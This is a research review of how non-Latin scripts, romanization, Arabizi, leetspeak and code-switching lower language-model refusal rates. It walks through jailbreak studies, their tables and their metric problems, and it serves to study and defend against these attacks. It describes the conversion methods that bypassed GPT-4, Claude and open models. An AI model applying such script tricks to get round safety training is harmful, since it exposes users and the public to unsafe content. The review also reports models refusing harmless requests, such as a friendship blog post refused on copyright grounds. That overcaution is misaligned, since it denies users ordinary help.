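# Non-Latin Scripts, Romanization and Transliteration in Language Model Safety Failures

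## Scripts, romanization and how a language model reads them

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, refuse many requests for harmful help because their developers train them to. That training has to work for users who write in many languages and often write one language in more than one way. A Hindi speaker, for example, can type a sentence in Devanagari, the standard script for Hindi, or in Latin letters. Researchers have given models the same harmful requests in both scripts and compared refusal rates. In some experiments, models refuse the Latin version far less often. Others find no difference or the reverse, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the experimenters count as a failure.

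### One language, several ways of writing it

A script is a set of characters people use to write a language. A language's native script is the one it normally appears in when printed, such as Devanagari for Hindi or Arabic script for Arabic. Transliteration rewrites text in another script by mapping letters or sounds, without translating it. Romanization is transliteration into Latin letters. For example, *aap kaise hain* ("how are you?"), from *The Invisible Gap* (2026), is a Hindi greeting written in Latin letters.

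Some romanization follows a fixed scheme. Pinyin, the standard system for Mandarin, gives each syllable one spelling. ISO 15919, an international standard for the scripts of South Asia, distinguishes similar letters with dots and bars. ITRANS, a scheme for plain keyboards, uses capitals instead. The Hindi word for corruption, भ्रष्टाचार, is written *bhraṣṭācāra* in ISO 15919 and *bhraShTAchAra* in ITRANS. Software can convert the ITRANS spelling back to the exact Devanagari.

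Hardly anyone types like that in a chat. Roark, Wolf-Sonkin and colleagues (2020), in *Processing South Asian Languages Written in the Latin Script*, cite a blog's comment thread in which the same word appears as *bhrastachar*, *bhrashtachar*, *barashtachaar* and *bharastachar*. South Asian languages have no Latin spelling system in common use, so people write roughly what they hear. They drop the final *a* because Hindi speakers do not pronounce it. They write the same Devanagari sign as *sam* in *sampurn* ("complete"), where the lips are already closing for the *p*, and as *san* in *sanskrit*.

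Benton, Gutkin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification*, report that annotators supplied an average of 2.8 Latin spellings per word for 265,000 words from 11 South Asian languages. This variety in spelling matters for interpreting experiments, because researchers often romanize their test prompts with a program. One widely used program, IndicXlit, imitates informal spelling, but Benton and colleagues point out that it spelled each word the same way every time. A classifier trained on its output correctly identified the language of 96.0% of sentences romanized by the program and 80.4% of sentences romanized by people. Experiments with program-romanized prompts therefore test text that is spelled more consistently than what users write.

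Keyboards partly explain why people romanize. Roark and colleagues note that native-script keyboards for Brahmic scripts, which include Devanagari, are less common than Latin input, and that people romanize most in text messages, on WhatsApp and on social media. In one corpus of patients' WhatsApp messages, 83% of the Hindi messages were in Latin letters. But writers of Urdu and Sindhi also romanize widely, even though their Perso-Arabic script is fairly easy to fit on a keyboard.

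Arabic has an informal romanization called Arabizi, or chatspeak, in which digits stand for sounds that English letters lack. *Jailbreaking LLMs with Arabic Transliteration and Arabizi* (Al Ghanim, Almohaimeed and colleagues, 2024) lists 7 for ح, 3 for ع and 9 for ص, among others, so صباح ("morning") becomes *9ba7*. Young native speakers use Arabizi for texting, some because they are unsure of written Arabic or lack an Arabic keyboard. Learners and transcribers prefer a form with accented letters, *ṣbāḥ*, and Al Ghanim and colleagues call only this form transliteration.

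Code-mixing, which many papers call code-switching, means using words of two languages in one sentence, as in the Hindi-English "Hinglish" of *kal meeting cancel ho gayi* ("the meeting got cancelled yesterday"). It differs from romanization, though the two often occur together. A code-mixed prompt changes some of the words as well as the letters, so when a model refuses it less often, researchers cannot attribute the difference to the script alone.

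### Bytes and tokens

The Unicode standard assigns characters numbers called code points, and the common UTF-8 encoding stores each code point as one to four bytes. A basic Latin letter takes one byte and a Devanagari character takes three. The greeting नमस्ते consists of six code points: four consonants, a sign that removes the vowel after *s*, and a sign for the final *e*. It therefore takes 18 bytes, while the seven letters of the Latin *namaste* take seven.

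Before text reaches the model, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are fragments from a fixed vocabulary that the developers compile from frequent character sequences. According to the University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series*, a sequence that is rare in the text used to build that vocabulary never gets its own token and stays a string of single bytes. Text in scripts that are scarce in the data therefore breaks into many small pieces.

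*ROMANSETU* (Husain, Dabre and colleagues, 2024) counted tokens per word for Llama 2, a largely English model that Meta released in 2023. A Hindi word took 7.36 tokens on average in Devanagari and 2.98 after romanization by IndicXlit. For Gujarati the figures were 18.44 and 3.39. These counts apply only to Llama 2's tokenizer, because different models use different encodings, as OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* explains. Vocabularies have also grown. OpenAI's went from 100,277 entries in the GPT-4 tokenizer to 200,019 in a later one, which leaves more room for sequences from other scripts. The gap is therefore probably smaller for a current model than for Llama 2.

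Romanized text takes far fewer tokens than native script, but the base Llama 2 model translated the two about equally well. Husain and colleagues had it translate five Indian languages into English and scored the results from 0 to 100 by their overlap with reference translations. With one worked example in the prompt, it scored 22.46 from native script and 22.52 from romanized text. Further training on about 500 million words per language raised the scores to 38.54 and 42.53. Romanized text then led by about 4 points, but the training had added at least 16 points to each score. Results on other tasks were mixed. On a test of everyday cause and effect, the base model, given three examples, scored 25.43 in native script and 8.12 in romanized text. On a test of logical inference, it scored 21.1 in native script and 31.16 in romanized text.

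Romanization can also lose information. Without tone marks, the Chinese words for mother (妈) and horse (马) are both *ma*. In *One Script Instead of Hundreds?*, Ebing, Keller and Glavaš (2026) trained small models from scratch on the same documents in native and romanized form. The native and romanized models performed about equally across five tasks for Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Vietnamese. For Chinese, the score fell from 78.4 to 74.1 with a romanizer that outputs only plain Latin letters, and a more faithful romanizer recovered about half of the loss.

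How much a model benefits from Latin letters seems to depend on whether they form strings already in its vocabulary. *Happiness is Sharing a Vocabulary* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared romanized text with a cipher that shifted each romanized letter along the alphabet by a different amount for each language. The cipher keeps the Latin characters but destroys the strings that languages share, such as the *ada* in English *canada* and Korean *kaenada*. Romanization beat the cipher, the native script and a phonetic alphabet in 11 of 12 settings, which the researchers attribute to longer shared tokens. The models were small and the tasks were unrelated to safety, but if familiar strings affect ordinary tasks this much, they may also have some effect on refusals.

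### Refusal training and its reach

Developers build a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large and varied body of text, and by doing so it learns languages, facts and formats, as well as harmful content. The developers then fine-tune it to follow instructions and avoid certain behavior. People or other models judge candidate answers, and training makes the preferred ones more likely. For a request that the developer disallows, the preferred answer is a refusal.

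Safety training uses far less text than pretraining, and the text is less varied. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) call the resulting weakness mismatched generalization. A model can handle kinds of input that pretraining covered but safety training did not, and it responds to them "without safety considerations". Their clearest example was Base64, which encodes text as a random-looking string of letters and digits. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, leading models at the time, had evidently learned Base64 in pretraining, and they followed harmful instructions in Base64 that they refused in plain English. Wei and colleagues, who had no access to the training data, suggested that safety training had probably never included such input. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes the same idea as a kind of overfitting, in which a model mainly refuses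 requests that resemble its training examples.

Romanized Hindi is a less clear-cut case than Base64. People write it every day, so a developer may well have included some in the safety data, and outsiders can seldom find out. The model also may not read it well. Mismatched generalization means that pretraining generalized to more kinds of input than safety training did, but it doesn't specify which step between reading the characters and refusing the request fails.

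### What counts as a failure to refuse

A model that does not refuse a harmful prompt has not necessarily given a harmful answer. Al Ghanim and colleagues sorted answers by hand into five categories: direct refusals; refusals in the form of advice, where the model warns against the request or steers toward something benign; answers that only translated the prompt or converted it into Arabic script; answers that misunderstood the prompt; and clearly unsafe answers.

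These labels yield two different rates. The non-refusal rate is the share of all harmful prompts that the model does not refuse, whether it translates, misunderstands or complies. The unsafe-answer rate is the share that receives a relevant and harmful answer. If a model refuses 40 of 100 harmful prompts, translates 15, misunderstands 35 and answers 10 harmfully, its non-refusal rate is 60% and its unsafe-answer rate is 10%. Papers use "attack success rate" for either figure, so a reader who compares two papers without checking which one each reports can mistake misunderstood prompts for harmful answers.

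*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026), a benchmark of harmful prompts in 18 languages, counts an answer as a success unless an automatic judge classifies it as a refusal. It first discards garbled answers and answers in the wrong language, but a fluent answer that misunderstands the prompt passes this filter. Wei and colleagues used a stricter measure that counted only on-topic answers and set aside unclear and off-topic ones, without grading accuracy. The definition of refusal can also vary. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) distinguishes explicit refusals from implicit ones, where the reader has to infer that the model is declining. A program that searches for stock phrases such as "I can't help with that" will miss many implicit refusals and overstate the non-refusal rate.

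### Four explanations of a script effect

If a model refuses a request in Devanagari but not the same request in Latin letters, the simplest explanation is that safety training tied refusal to particular words, or to the tokens that spell them, so a new spelling fails to trigger it. Al Ghanim and colleagues lean toward this explanation for Arabic, and suggest a "learned connection to specific words".

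Alternatively, refusal may depend on meaning, but the model extracts too little meaning from the romanized text to detect harm. Ifebi and colleagues favor this explanation for romanization. They argue that rewriting a non-Latin language in Latin letters makes the model's internal representation of harm collapse before it reaches the refusal mechanism.

A model might also detect that a prompt is harmful and still answer it. The evidence comes from activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes a prompt. Refused and answered prompts separate along a particular direction in these activations, called the refusal direction, and refusal can be thought of as a threshold on it. Ifebi and colleagues found that for languages with a moderate amount of training text, such as Hindi and Swahili, a simple classifier could still tell harmful from harmless prompts by their activations,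 even though the models often complied with the harmful ones. The harm signal was present but fell short of the threshold. The study used ordinary translations in the usual scripts, so the result still needs to be tested on romanized text.

The last explanation is that a language's resource level, the amount of training text that exists for it, can differ enormously between its scripts. *FineWeb2* (2025), a web corpus for pretraining, holds about 22 million Hindi documents in Devanagari. In the cleaned part of MADLAD-400, another web corpus, Benton and colleagues counted 1.2 million romanized Hindi sentences, 142,700 romanized Tamil sentences, and no romanized Marathi. Although the first figure counts documents and the others count sentences, there is clearly far more Hindi text in Devanagari than in romanized form.

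Filtering makes romanized text even scarcer in training data. Corpus builders discard text whose language their software cannot identify with confidence, and software that is right nearly 99% of the time on the native scripts of India does much worse on romanized text. *Bhasha-Abhijnaanam* (2023) reported hardly any public romanized corpora for Indian languages. Developers have begun to generate the missing text. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) describes using a language model to romanize native-script text in 12 languages. Training on such data may by itself give a model a smaller script effect than its predecessors had.

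Each explanation leads one to expect something different.

| Explanation | Expected answers to harmful prompts | Expected in other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal responds to familiar strings | Relevant, harmful answers become common, so both rates rise | The model does harmless tasks equally well in both scripts; respelling a few key words changes the outcome |
| Refusal responds to meaning, but the model reads the text poorly | Misunderstandings multiply; the non-refusal rate rises much more than the unsafe-answer rate | Harmless tasks suffer too; activations no longer separate harmful from harmless prompts |
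| The model reads the meaning, but the harm signal is too weak | Both rates rise | Activations still separate harmful from harmless prompts; strengthening the signal restores refusals |
| The language is rarer in that script | The gap follows the amount of text, whichever script is the rarer | More training text in the rarer script narrows the gap; a language with plenty of text in both scripts shows little |

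The familiar-strings and weak-signal explanations both predict fluent harmful compliance, so a model's answers alone cannot distinguish them. Scarcity could cause any of the other three problems, because a model trained on little romanized Tamil may lack the strings, the comprehension or the strength of signal. Scarcity is also easy to rule out too soon. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that weakness to transliteration depends on script and not on resource level, but they assign each language to a single resource tier, so Hindi stays in the same tier after romanization, however little romanized Hindi the model was trained on.

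## Arabic script, transliteration and Arabizi compared by hand-labelled answers

In 2024, Al Ghanim and colleagues made the earliest direct comparison of scripts, giving two chatbots the same harmful requests in Arabic script and in several Latin spellings. They used GPT-3.5 to translate the 520 requests in AdvBench, a public English test set, into standard Arabic. They then proofread the translations and converted each prompt letter by letter with a fixed table. For example, حلو ("sweet") becomes *ḥlū* in accented transliteration and *7lw* in Arabizi. A third version, Arabizi without digits, replaces each digit with the nearest English sound, giving *hlw*.

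The models were Claude 3 Sonnet, from early 2024, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Newer models have replaced both, and Anthropic retired Claude 3 Sonnet on 21 July 2025, according to its *model deprecations* page. For the main results, the researchers set the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose the most probable token at each step, so its answers vary little between runs.

People labeled the answers because software would have misjudged many of them. One model answered a request about a weapon with information about an Egyptian desert of the same name. Two annotators read the output and settled on the five categories in the table below. They added advice refusals after finding answers that never declined outright, such as an article about peace when the request was for one promoting violence. That category is hard to apply, since a model that misread the request might also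 write about peace. Al Ghanim and colleagues don't report how often the two annotators agreed on individual answers.

### Refusals fell much further than unsafe answers rose

The table gives the percentage of the 520 prompts in each category.

| Model and form | Direct refusal | Advice refusal | Translation | Misunderstood | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Arabic script | 92.12 | 3.08 | 0 | 2.31 | 2.50 |
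| GPT-4, accented transliteration | 13.27 | 22.50 | 23.46 | 28.65 | 12.12 |
| GPT-4, Arabizi without digits | 13.08 | 19.23 | 11.15 | 46.35 | 10.19 |
| GPT-4, Arabizi with digits | 11.73 | 5.38 | 18.46 | 60.96 | 3.46 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, Arabic script | 98.46 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, accented transliteration | 80.19 | 10.00 | 0 | 7.12 | 2.88 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, Arabizi without digits | 45.58 | 15.19 | 1.73 | 32.88 | 4.62 |
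| Claude 3 Sonnet, Arabizi with digits | 34.81 | 10.00 | 1.35 | 52.12 | 1.92 |

GPT-4's non-refusal rate, the sum of the last three columns, rose from about 5% in Arabic script to 64% in accented transliteration and 83% in Arabizi with digits. The unsafe-answer rate rose far less. In Arabizi with digits, it was only about one percentage point higher than in Arabic script, because GPT-4 misunderstood most of the prompts. Arabizi with digits was the least dangerous of the three Latin forms for GPT-4, but counting every non-refusal as a successful attack would rank it as the most dangerous.

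Claude handled accented transliteration much better, misunderstanding only 7% of those prompts and refusing 90%. It gave unsafe answers most often in Arabizi without digits, whereas GPT-4 did so most often in accented transliteration. Claude gave few unsafe answers overall, with one in Arabic script and between 10 and 24 in each Latin form.

Leetspeak, which replaces letters in English words with digits, raised GPT-4's unsafe-answer rate from 0.38% to 3.46%, the same rate as Arabizi with digits. Claude refused nearly all leetspeak prompts. Odd spelling can therefore weaken refusals without changing the language or script, at least in GPT-4. The researchers also tried a known manipulation in Arabic script that invites the model to begin by agreeing. They describe the models as robust to it, and Claude's unsafe-answer rate stayed below 1%, but GPT-4's rose from 2.50% to 6.35%.

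### Unsafe answers among prompts refused or answered

A model that can't read a prompt can't give a relevant harmful answer to it, so a low unsafe-answer rate may reflect poor reading and not caution. One rough correction is to count only the prompts that the model either refused or answered harmfully:

conditional rate = unsafe answers ÷ (direct refusals + advice refusals + unsafe answers)

In accented transliteration, GPT-4 gave 69 direct refusals, 117 advice refusals and 63 unsafe answers, so 25% of these 249 answers were unsafe. The same conditional rate was 2.6% in Arabic script (13 of 508), 24% in Arabizi without digits (53 of 221) and 17% in Arabizi with digits (18 of 107). By this measure, Arabizi with digits was more than six times as risky as Arabic script, although their overall unsafe-answer rates were nearly the same. Claude's conditional rates were lower but also rose, from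 0.2% in Arabic script to 3% in accented transliteration, 7% in Arabizi without digits and 4% in Arabizi with digits.

The Latin-text prompts that GPT-4 understood are not a random sample, so the higher conditional rate does not establish that it refused them much less reliably than prompts in Arabic script. The understood prompts may be the ones with short sentences and common words, and those may also be milder requests that GPT-4 was more likely to answer in any script. The conditional rate would then rise even if GPT-4 treated every request it understood just as it did in Arabic script.

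Counting the same prompts across scripts puts an upper limit on how much selection can explain. GPT-4 answered only 13 prompts harmfully in Arabic script. If all 13 were among the 107 that it refused or answered harmfully in Arabizi with digits, they would make up 12% of that group, so selection could account for much of the observed 17%. In accented transliteration, the same 13 would make up only 5% of the 249 prompts refused or answered harmfully, against an observed 25%. At least 50 prompts got a harmful answer in accented transliteration but not in Arabic script. GPT-4 may have come close to answering some of these harmfully in Arabic script too, but the change of spelling clearly altered the outcome.

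The conditional rate also depends on whether the denominator includes translations. They could be included, since a model that translates a prompt correctly has understood it. GPT-4's rate then falls from 25% to 17% in accented transliteration and from 17% to 9% in Arabizi with digits. Both of the lower rates are still well above the 2.6% in Arabic script.

Refusals bias the conditional rate in the other direction, making it too low, because a model can refuse a prompt it has not understood. Such a refusal is counted in the denominator, while a harmless answer to such a prompt is classed as a misunderstanding and excluded. Claude apparently refused some prompts without understanding them. When asked in accented transliteration for a blog post encouraging friendship and love, it declined on copyright grounds, though it wrote the post when asked in English or in Arabic script.

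### Do refusals depend on particular words?

Al Ghanim and colleagues used odd refusals like these to argue that refusal is tied to particular words. Claude tended to cite copyright when refusing prompts in accented transliteration that combined a verb such as "write" or "create" with a noun such as "article" or "song". About 14% of its refusals in accented transliteration cited copyright. In Arabic script, certain phrases led GPT-4 to introduce itself as a Google assistant while refusing.

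To test the explanation, the researchers collected 24 prompts that had produced the Google refusal and 438 that GPT-4 had refused in the ordinary way. They had another model misspell words in each prompt, still in Arabic script, so that a native speaker would understand the sentence if they heard it. GPT-4 then gave unsafe answers to 18.75% of the Google group and 0.88% of the others.

This fits the idea that refusal depends on familiar strings, since the script and the intended meaning stayed the same. But 18.75% of 24 prompts is only four or five answers. Across both groups, misspelling produced unsafe answers to less than 2% of the prompts, while accented transliteration produced them for at least 10% of the prompts that had not received an unsafe answer in Arabic script. This suggests that links to a few words account for only a small part of the effect, but it doesn't rule out the word-link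 explanation, because a transliterated prompt differs from the original far more than a misspelled one.

The matching test on Claude is harder to interpret. Unsafe answers rose from 1.67% to 14.17% for 60 prompts that had led to copyright refusals, and from 0% to 5.06% for 395 others. But the altered prompts mixed the two scripts and contained extra words, so the spelling was not the only change. The two groups also differed at the start, when Claude directly refused all of the 395 prompts but only 37% of the 60.

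The researchers also tested a defense on GPT-4. They instructed it to work out the meaning of a prompt in accented transliteration, translate it into English using its knowledge of sounds and common word combinations, and then answer. Unsafe answers fell from 12.12% to 0.77%, and direct and advice refusals together rose from 36% to 83%. This is the largest improvement in the study, but it does not show why GPT-4 originally failed to refuse. Translation clarifies the meaning and restores familiar English words, so it should help under either the poor-reading or the familiar-strings explanation. Al Ghanim and colleagues did not report how the instruction affected harmless requests at scale.

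GPT-4's own conversions into Arabic script are more specific evidence that it read the text poorly. Some contained wrong words, apparently because it replaced Latin letters one at a time without regard to which words made sense together. Llama 2 showed a similar pattern with no change of script. In ordinary Arabic, which Meta did not intend it to handle, the 7-billion-parameter version misunderstood 53% of the prompts and answered 6.73% unsafely. In English it refused more than 99%. A model that has learned too little of a language can therefore misunderstand many prompts and give moderately more unsafe answers even when the text is in the language's usual script.

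### What a letter table leaves out

Arabic script usually omits short vowels, and so does a letter-by-letter conversion, but people who type Arabizi often include them. *Romanized Arabic Across Dialects* (Keleg, Ben Abdallah and colleagues, 2026) gives four common spellings of حبيبي ("my love"): *7abibi*, *7bbi*, *7abebe* and *7bibi*. Al Ghanim and colleagues made their own conversion table to keep the conversion consistent, and it would produce *7byby*. Real Arabizi spelling varies, like that of informally romanized Hindi. Keleg and colleagues cite an earlier study that found 69 Latin spellings of the phrase *in shāʾ Allāh* ("God willing") in comments by Algerian users.

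Users also write Arabizi mainly in their own dialects, which differ from standard Arabic in vocabulary and grammar. Keleg and colleagues surveyed 189 Arabic speakers, most of them from five countries, and found that spelling varied systematically by country, such as in how people write the letters ج and ق. A standard Arabic sentence converted letter by letter with a table is therefore unusual text. It combines formal vocabulary with the digits used in informal messages, and it lacks the vowels that would help a reader.

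This probably made the prompts harder to understand than real Arabizi, which would have inflated the number of misunderstandings. The effect on unsafe answers is unclear, because a model that reads natural Arabizi better might recognize and refuse more harmful requests, or it might answer more of them. Comparing the versions with and without digits gives some indication of how much familiarity matters. Dropping the digits loses information, since ح and ه both become *h*, yet misunderstandings fell from 61% to 46% for GPT-4 and from 52% to 33% for Claude. Unsafe answers rose in both models.

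Accented transliteration produced GPT-4's highest unsafe-answer rate, but Al Ghanim and colleagues note that Arabic speakers are more likely to type Arabizi to a chatbot.

### Later tests of Arabizi

No published study appears to have repeated this experiment on current frontier models. Ifebi and colleagues include Arabic in their eighteen-language benchmark, but their measure counts fluent misunderstandings as successes. The closest follow-up, *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna, 2026), tested five small open models on 210 harmful and 520 harmless prompts, comparing standard Arabic, two dialects, misspelled Arabic and Arabizi. The added harmless prompts show whether a model refuses Arabizi for its content or refuses it indiscriminately.

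The table gives the percentage of prompts that each model refused. The last column shows the result after the researchers trained the model further on a mixture of helpful answers and refusals in standard Arabic.

| Model | Harmful, standard Arabic | Harmful, Arabizi | Harmless, standard Arabic | Harmless, Arabizi | Harmful, Arabizi, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 94.8 | 70.0 | 10.8 | 45.0 | 74.8 |
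| Fanar 9B | 93.3 | 43.8 | 5.8 | 3.3 | 53.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 94.3 | 83.8 | 16.0 | 49.6 | 88.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.2 | 22.9 | 6.0 | 14.6 | 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6 | 30.0 | 4.0 | 8.3 | 43.3 |

All five models, including two built for Arabic, ALLaM and Fanar, refused fewer harmful prompts in Arabizi. Llama 3 looks the safest, but it also refused half of the harmless prompts, so many of its refusals probably had little to do with harm. The gap between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts shrank from 78 to 34 percentage points. For Qwen2.5 3B, the gap shrank from 80 to 8 points, so it barely distinguished the two kinds of prompt.

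Misspelling words within Arabic script lowered refusals of harmful prompts by 3 to 16 points, compared with 10 to 63 points for Arabizi. This suggests that a few unfamiliar spellings are not enough to defeat refusal. However, Arabizi changes every word and removes the native script.

Zbib and colleagues wrote the Arabizi with GPT-4o-mini instead of a rigid letter table, but the text was not always natural. Annotators checked 30 examples and rated 22 as natural or mostly natural, 6 as understandable but unnatural, and 2 as invalid or changed in meaning. The automatic judge used to identify refusals was 77.5% accurate on Arabizi, compared with 87.5% to 95% on the other forms. Errors on that scale could explain Llama 3's drop of about 10 points but are unlikely to explain the two Qwen models' drops of about 60 points. Human annotators agreed on only 75% of the Arabizi answers.

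Unlike the 2024 study, this one can't show how many Arabizi answers were harmful. In a hand check covering all the forms, 25 of 44 non-refusals to harmful prompts (57%) were harmful, 9 were partial refusals, 6 were confused or irrelevant, and 4 redirected the user safely. Only ten of the 44 were in Arabizi, too few for a separate breakdown. The overall 57% is a poor estimate for Arabizi, since only 4% of GPT-4's non-refusals in Arabizi with digits were unsafe in the 2024 study.

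Recent models do well on some Arabic safety tests, but those tests mostly cover standard Arabic and dialects. Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *ArabicDialectSafety*, gave seven models 500 prompts in standard Arabic and five dialects. Unsafe-answer rates ranged from 0.2% for Qwen3.6-plus to 4.6% for GPT-4o-mini, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.6%. *Jais 3* (2026) reports refusal rates above 92% for a family of models built for Arabic, tested on 1,254 harmful prompts, mostly in standard Arabic. Neither result is strong evidence of how the same models would handle Arabizi, since ALLaM also refused 95% of harmful prompts in standard Arabic but only 70% in Arabizi.

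Automatic judges make errors even on standard Arabic. Abed, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Redteaming Leading Arabic LLMs with ASAS*, found that GPT-4o recognized only about 22% of the answers that human experts had marked unsafe. *Jais 2* (2026) describes the opposite error on another Arabic benchmark, where GPT-4o flagged many answers that people considered safe. *SalamahBench* (2026) sorts answers into refusal, safe, controversial and unsafe, with no separate category for misunderstandings. A future Arabizi test would need such a category and people to apply it, especially since safety filters may also misread Arabizi.

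The extra training in the study by Zbib and colleagues gives more direct evidence on whether safety training responds to spelling or to meaning. Its refusals were all in standard Arabic, yet refusals of harmful Arabizi prompts rose by 5 to 13 points in all five models. In Qwen2.5 7B they rose by 13 points while refusals of harmless Arabizi prompts rose by only 3, so the model had not just become more likely to refuse everything. Some of what it learned from standard Arabic evidently carried over to another script. But after the training it still refused only 43.3% of harmful prompts in Arabizi, compared with 92.4% on a larger test in standard Arabic, where its refusals had risen by more than 22 points.

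Zbib and colleagues suspect that the lack of Arabizi in the safety data limited the transfer, but they did not test this by training a version with Arabizi refusals. Such a test would also need a model that already reads Arabizi well. *Nile-Chat* (2025) describes one candidate, a family of models trained to handle Egyptian Arabic in both Arabic and Latin script.

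## Separating script from resource level

Models may refuse Arabizi less often because it uses Latin letters, or because they saw so little of it in training. Most multilingual safety research cannot separate these explanations because it compares languages rather than different ways of writing one language. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize* (2025) describes the usual finding that models tend to give more unsafe answers in languages with less training text, though this depends on the benchmark. But those languages also differ from English in script, grammar, machine translation quality and how often developers include them in safety training. *LinguaSafe* (2025) reports large safety differences even between languages with similar resource levels, so something besides the amount of text must matter.

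*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) groups script and resource level together. It reports that harmful and harmless prompts separate less clearly in a model's activations when the prompts aren't in English, which weakens the refusal signal "particularly in underrepresented or non-Latin-script languages". It compares English with German, Chinese, Thai and Yoruba. German and Chinese have plenty of training text but use different scripts, while Yoruba has little text and uses Latin letters. Because there is only one language of each kind, a difference between German and Chinese could come from something other than script.

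Rewriting a prompt in another script avoids these differences, but the new form is usually much rarer in training text. To isolate the effect of script, researchers would need a language with similar amounts of training text in both scripts, or at least a count of the text in each.

### Eighteen languages in four written forms

Ifebi and colleagues varied both the language and how it was written. They took 385 harmful requests from AdvBench and had GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, write a harmless partner for each by replacing the harmful phrase. Human reviewers checked that the two prompts in each pair had the same structure and length. The researchers sorted the 18 languages into four tiers by amount of training text. The table also groups the languages by the script each is usually written in.

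| Tier | Latin script | Other scripts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most text) | English, Spanish, German, French | Chinese |
| 2 | None | Arabic, Russian, Korean, Japanese |
| 3 | Turkish, Indonesian, Swahili | Hindi |
| 4 (least text) | Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní, Javanese | None |

Google Translate produced all the translations, and each prompt appeared in four forms. Standard translation uses the output as is. Code-switching keeps the prompt in English and translates only the phrase that makes it harmful. "Translationese" is text translated from English into the other language, back into English, and into the other language again. Transliteration converts the standard translation into Latin letters, except for French and Spanish, which it converts into Cyrillic. Including the harmless partners, the benchmark contains 55,440 prompts.

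The conversions were rough. The French *une lettre* ("a letter") became уне леттре, which copies the spelling, including vowels that French speakers don't normally pronounce. The Chinese word for a letter, 信件, became *xin jian*, without tone marks.

The researchers tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Aya Expanse. They translated the answers back into English and used WildGuard, a classifier for harm and refusals, to identify refusals. The table gives non-refusal rates in percent for two languages that romanization rewrites completely and two that already use Latin letters.

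| Language and model | Standard translation | Translationese | Transliteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi, Llama | 15 | 48 | 99 |
| Korean, Aya | 14 | 51 | 98 |
| Scottish Gaelic, Qwen | 90 | Not stated | 0 |
| Yoruba, Qwen | 75 | Not stated | 0 |

In standard translation, models refused less often in languages with less training text. Llama's average non-refusal rate rose from about 8% in Tier 1 to over 70% in Tiers 3 and 4. Many of the highest rates were in Latin-script languages, such as Swahili (96% on Qwen, 95% on Aya) and Yoruba (100% on Llama). Hindi in Devanagari reached only 15% on Llama. A non-Latin script therefore doesn't weaken refusals by itself.

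Transliteration changed the order of the languages. Romanized Korean and Chinese reached 99% and 97% on Llama, and romanized Arabic reached 84% on Aya. The reported rates for French, Scottish Gaelic and Yoruba were 0%. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that the weakness is "mediated by script identity rather than resource level", and say that the split appears in all three models.

### Does script identity explain the split?

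The best evidence for separating script from resource level comes from changing the script within one language, as with the Hindi prompts on Llama. But Hindi has a single resource tier, which doesn't reflect how much rarer it is in Latin letters than in Devanagari.

Comparing across languages doesn't rule out resource level either. Romanization rewrites Korean or Hindi completely and should leave Yoruba or Zulu almost unchanged, so a large change in the first pair and little in the second would fit any explanation of a script effect. A proper test of resource level would measure whether the effect is smaller for languages with more romanized text. Hindi speakers romanize a great deal, so if the effect comes from a scarcity of romanized text, it should be smaller for Hindi than for Korean. On Llama, however, both reached 99%, too close to the maximum to reveal a difference. The benchmark also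 lacks a low-resource language with its own script, such as Lao or Amharic, so it can't show whether romanization still matters when the model reads the native script poorly.

Translationese raised non-refusals by 37 points for Korean on Aya and 33 points for Hindi on Llama without any change of script. The two extra rounds of translation may have made some requests too vague to be clearly harmful, or produced wording that safety training didn't cover. Either way, models of this size are sensitive to changes in the text other than romanization. Some of the romanization effect may have the same cause, especially when the conversion drops information.

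The non-refusal measure also doesn't show what the models wrote. Al Ghanim and colleagues found that GPT-4 misunderstood most of the Arabizi prompts it didn't refuse, and much smaller models reading Chinese without tone marks could easily do the same. Ifebi and colleagues argue that the failures are genuine because nearly all answers passed their coherence filter, but fluent answers to misunderstood prompts also pass that filter. They compared a random sample of WildGuard's labels with human judgments and found full agreement, but didn't give the sample's size. That check supports the refusal labels but doesn't test whether the other answers were harmful.

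Code-switching has the same problem. Non-refusal rates for code-switched Yoruba prompts were 62% on Aya and 82% on Llama, but a model that can't read the one Yoruba phrase in an English prompt may guess that it means something harmless and write about that.

The zeros are harder to believe than the high rates. Romanization might strip Yoruba's tone marks and the dots under some letters, and Scottish Gaelic's accents, but it would otherwise leave the text unchanged. Yet Qwen refused 10% of the original Gaelic prompts and all of the romanized ones. Losing a few accents could hardly cause that change, so an error in producing or scoring these prompts seems more likely.

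Other figures for Qwen are inconsistent. The paper reports changes from the English baseline of −38 points for romanized Yoruba, −44 for Scottish Gaelic and −48 for Russian. The text never states the baseline, but it must be at least 48%, because a rate can't fall below zero. Romanized Yoruba would then be at least 10% and Scottish Gaelic at least 4%, yet the paper gives 0% for both. A baseline of 48% would also be oddly high for plain English, which Ifebi and colleagues treat as each model's safest condition. By comparison, in the Arabizi study by Zbib and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 failed to refuse only 11% of harmful prompts in standard Arabic.

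The paper describes Qwen as 80% "refuse" in Tier 1, but that figure seems to count the combinations of language and form in which refusals dominate. Other figures in the same list, such as 31% and 88%, match 5 and 14 of the 16 combinations in a tier. For Aya in Tier 4, the paper gives 95% "comply", which would be 19 of 20 combinations. That allows only one exception, but transliterated Yoruba and Scottish Gaelic, both at 0% on Aya, are two.

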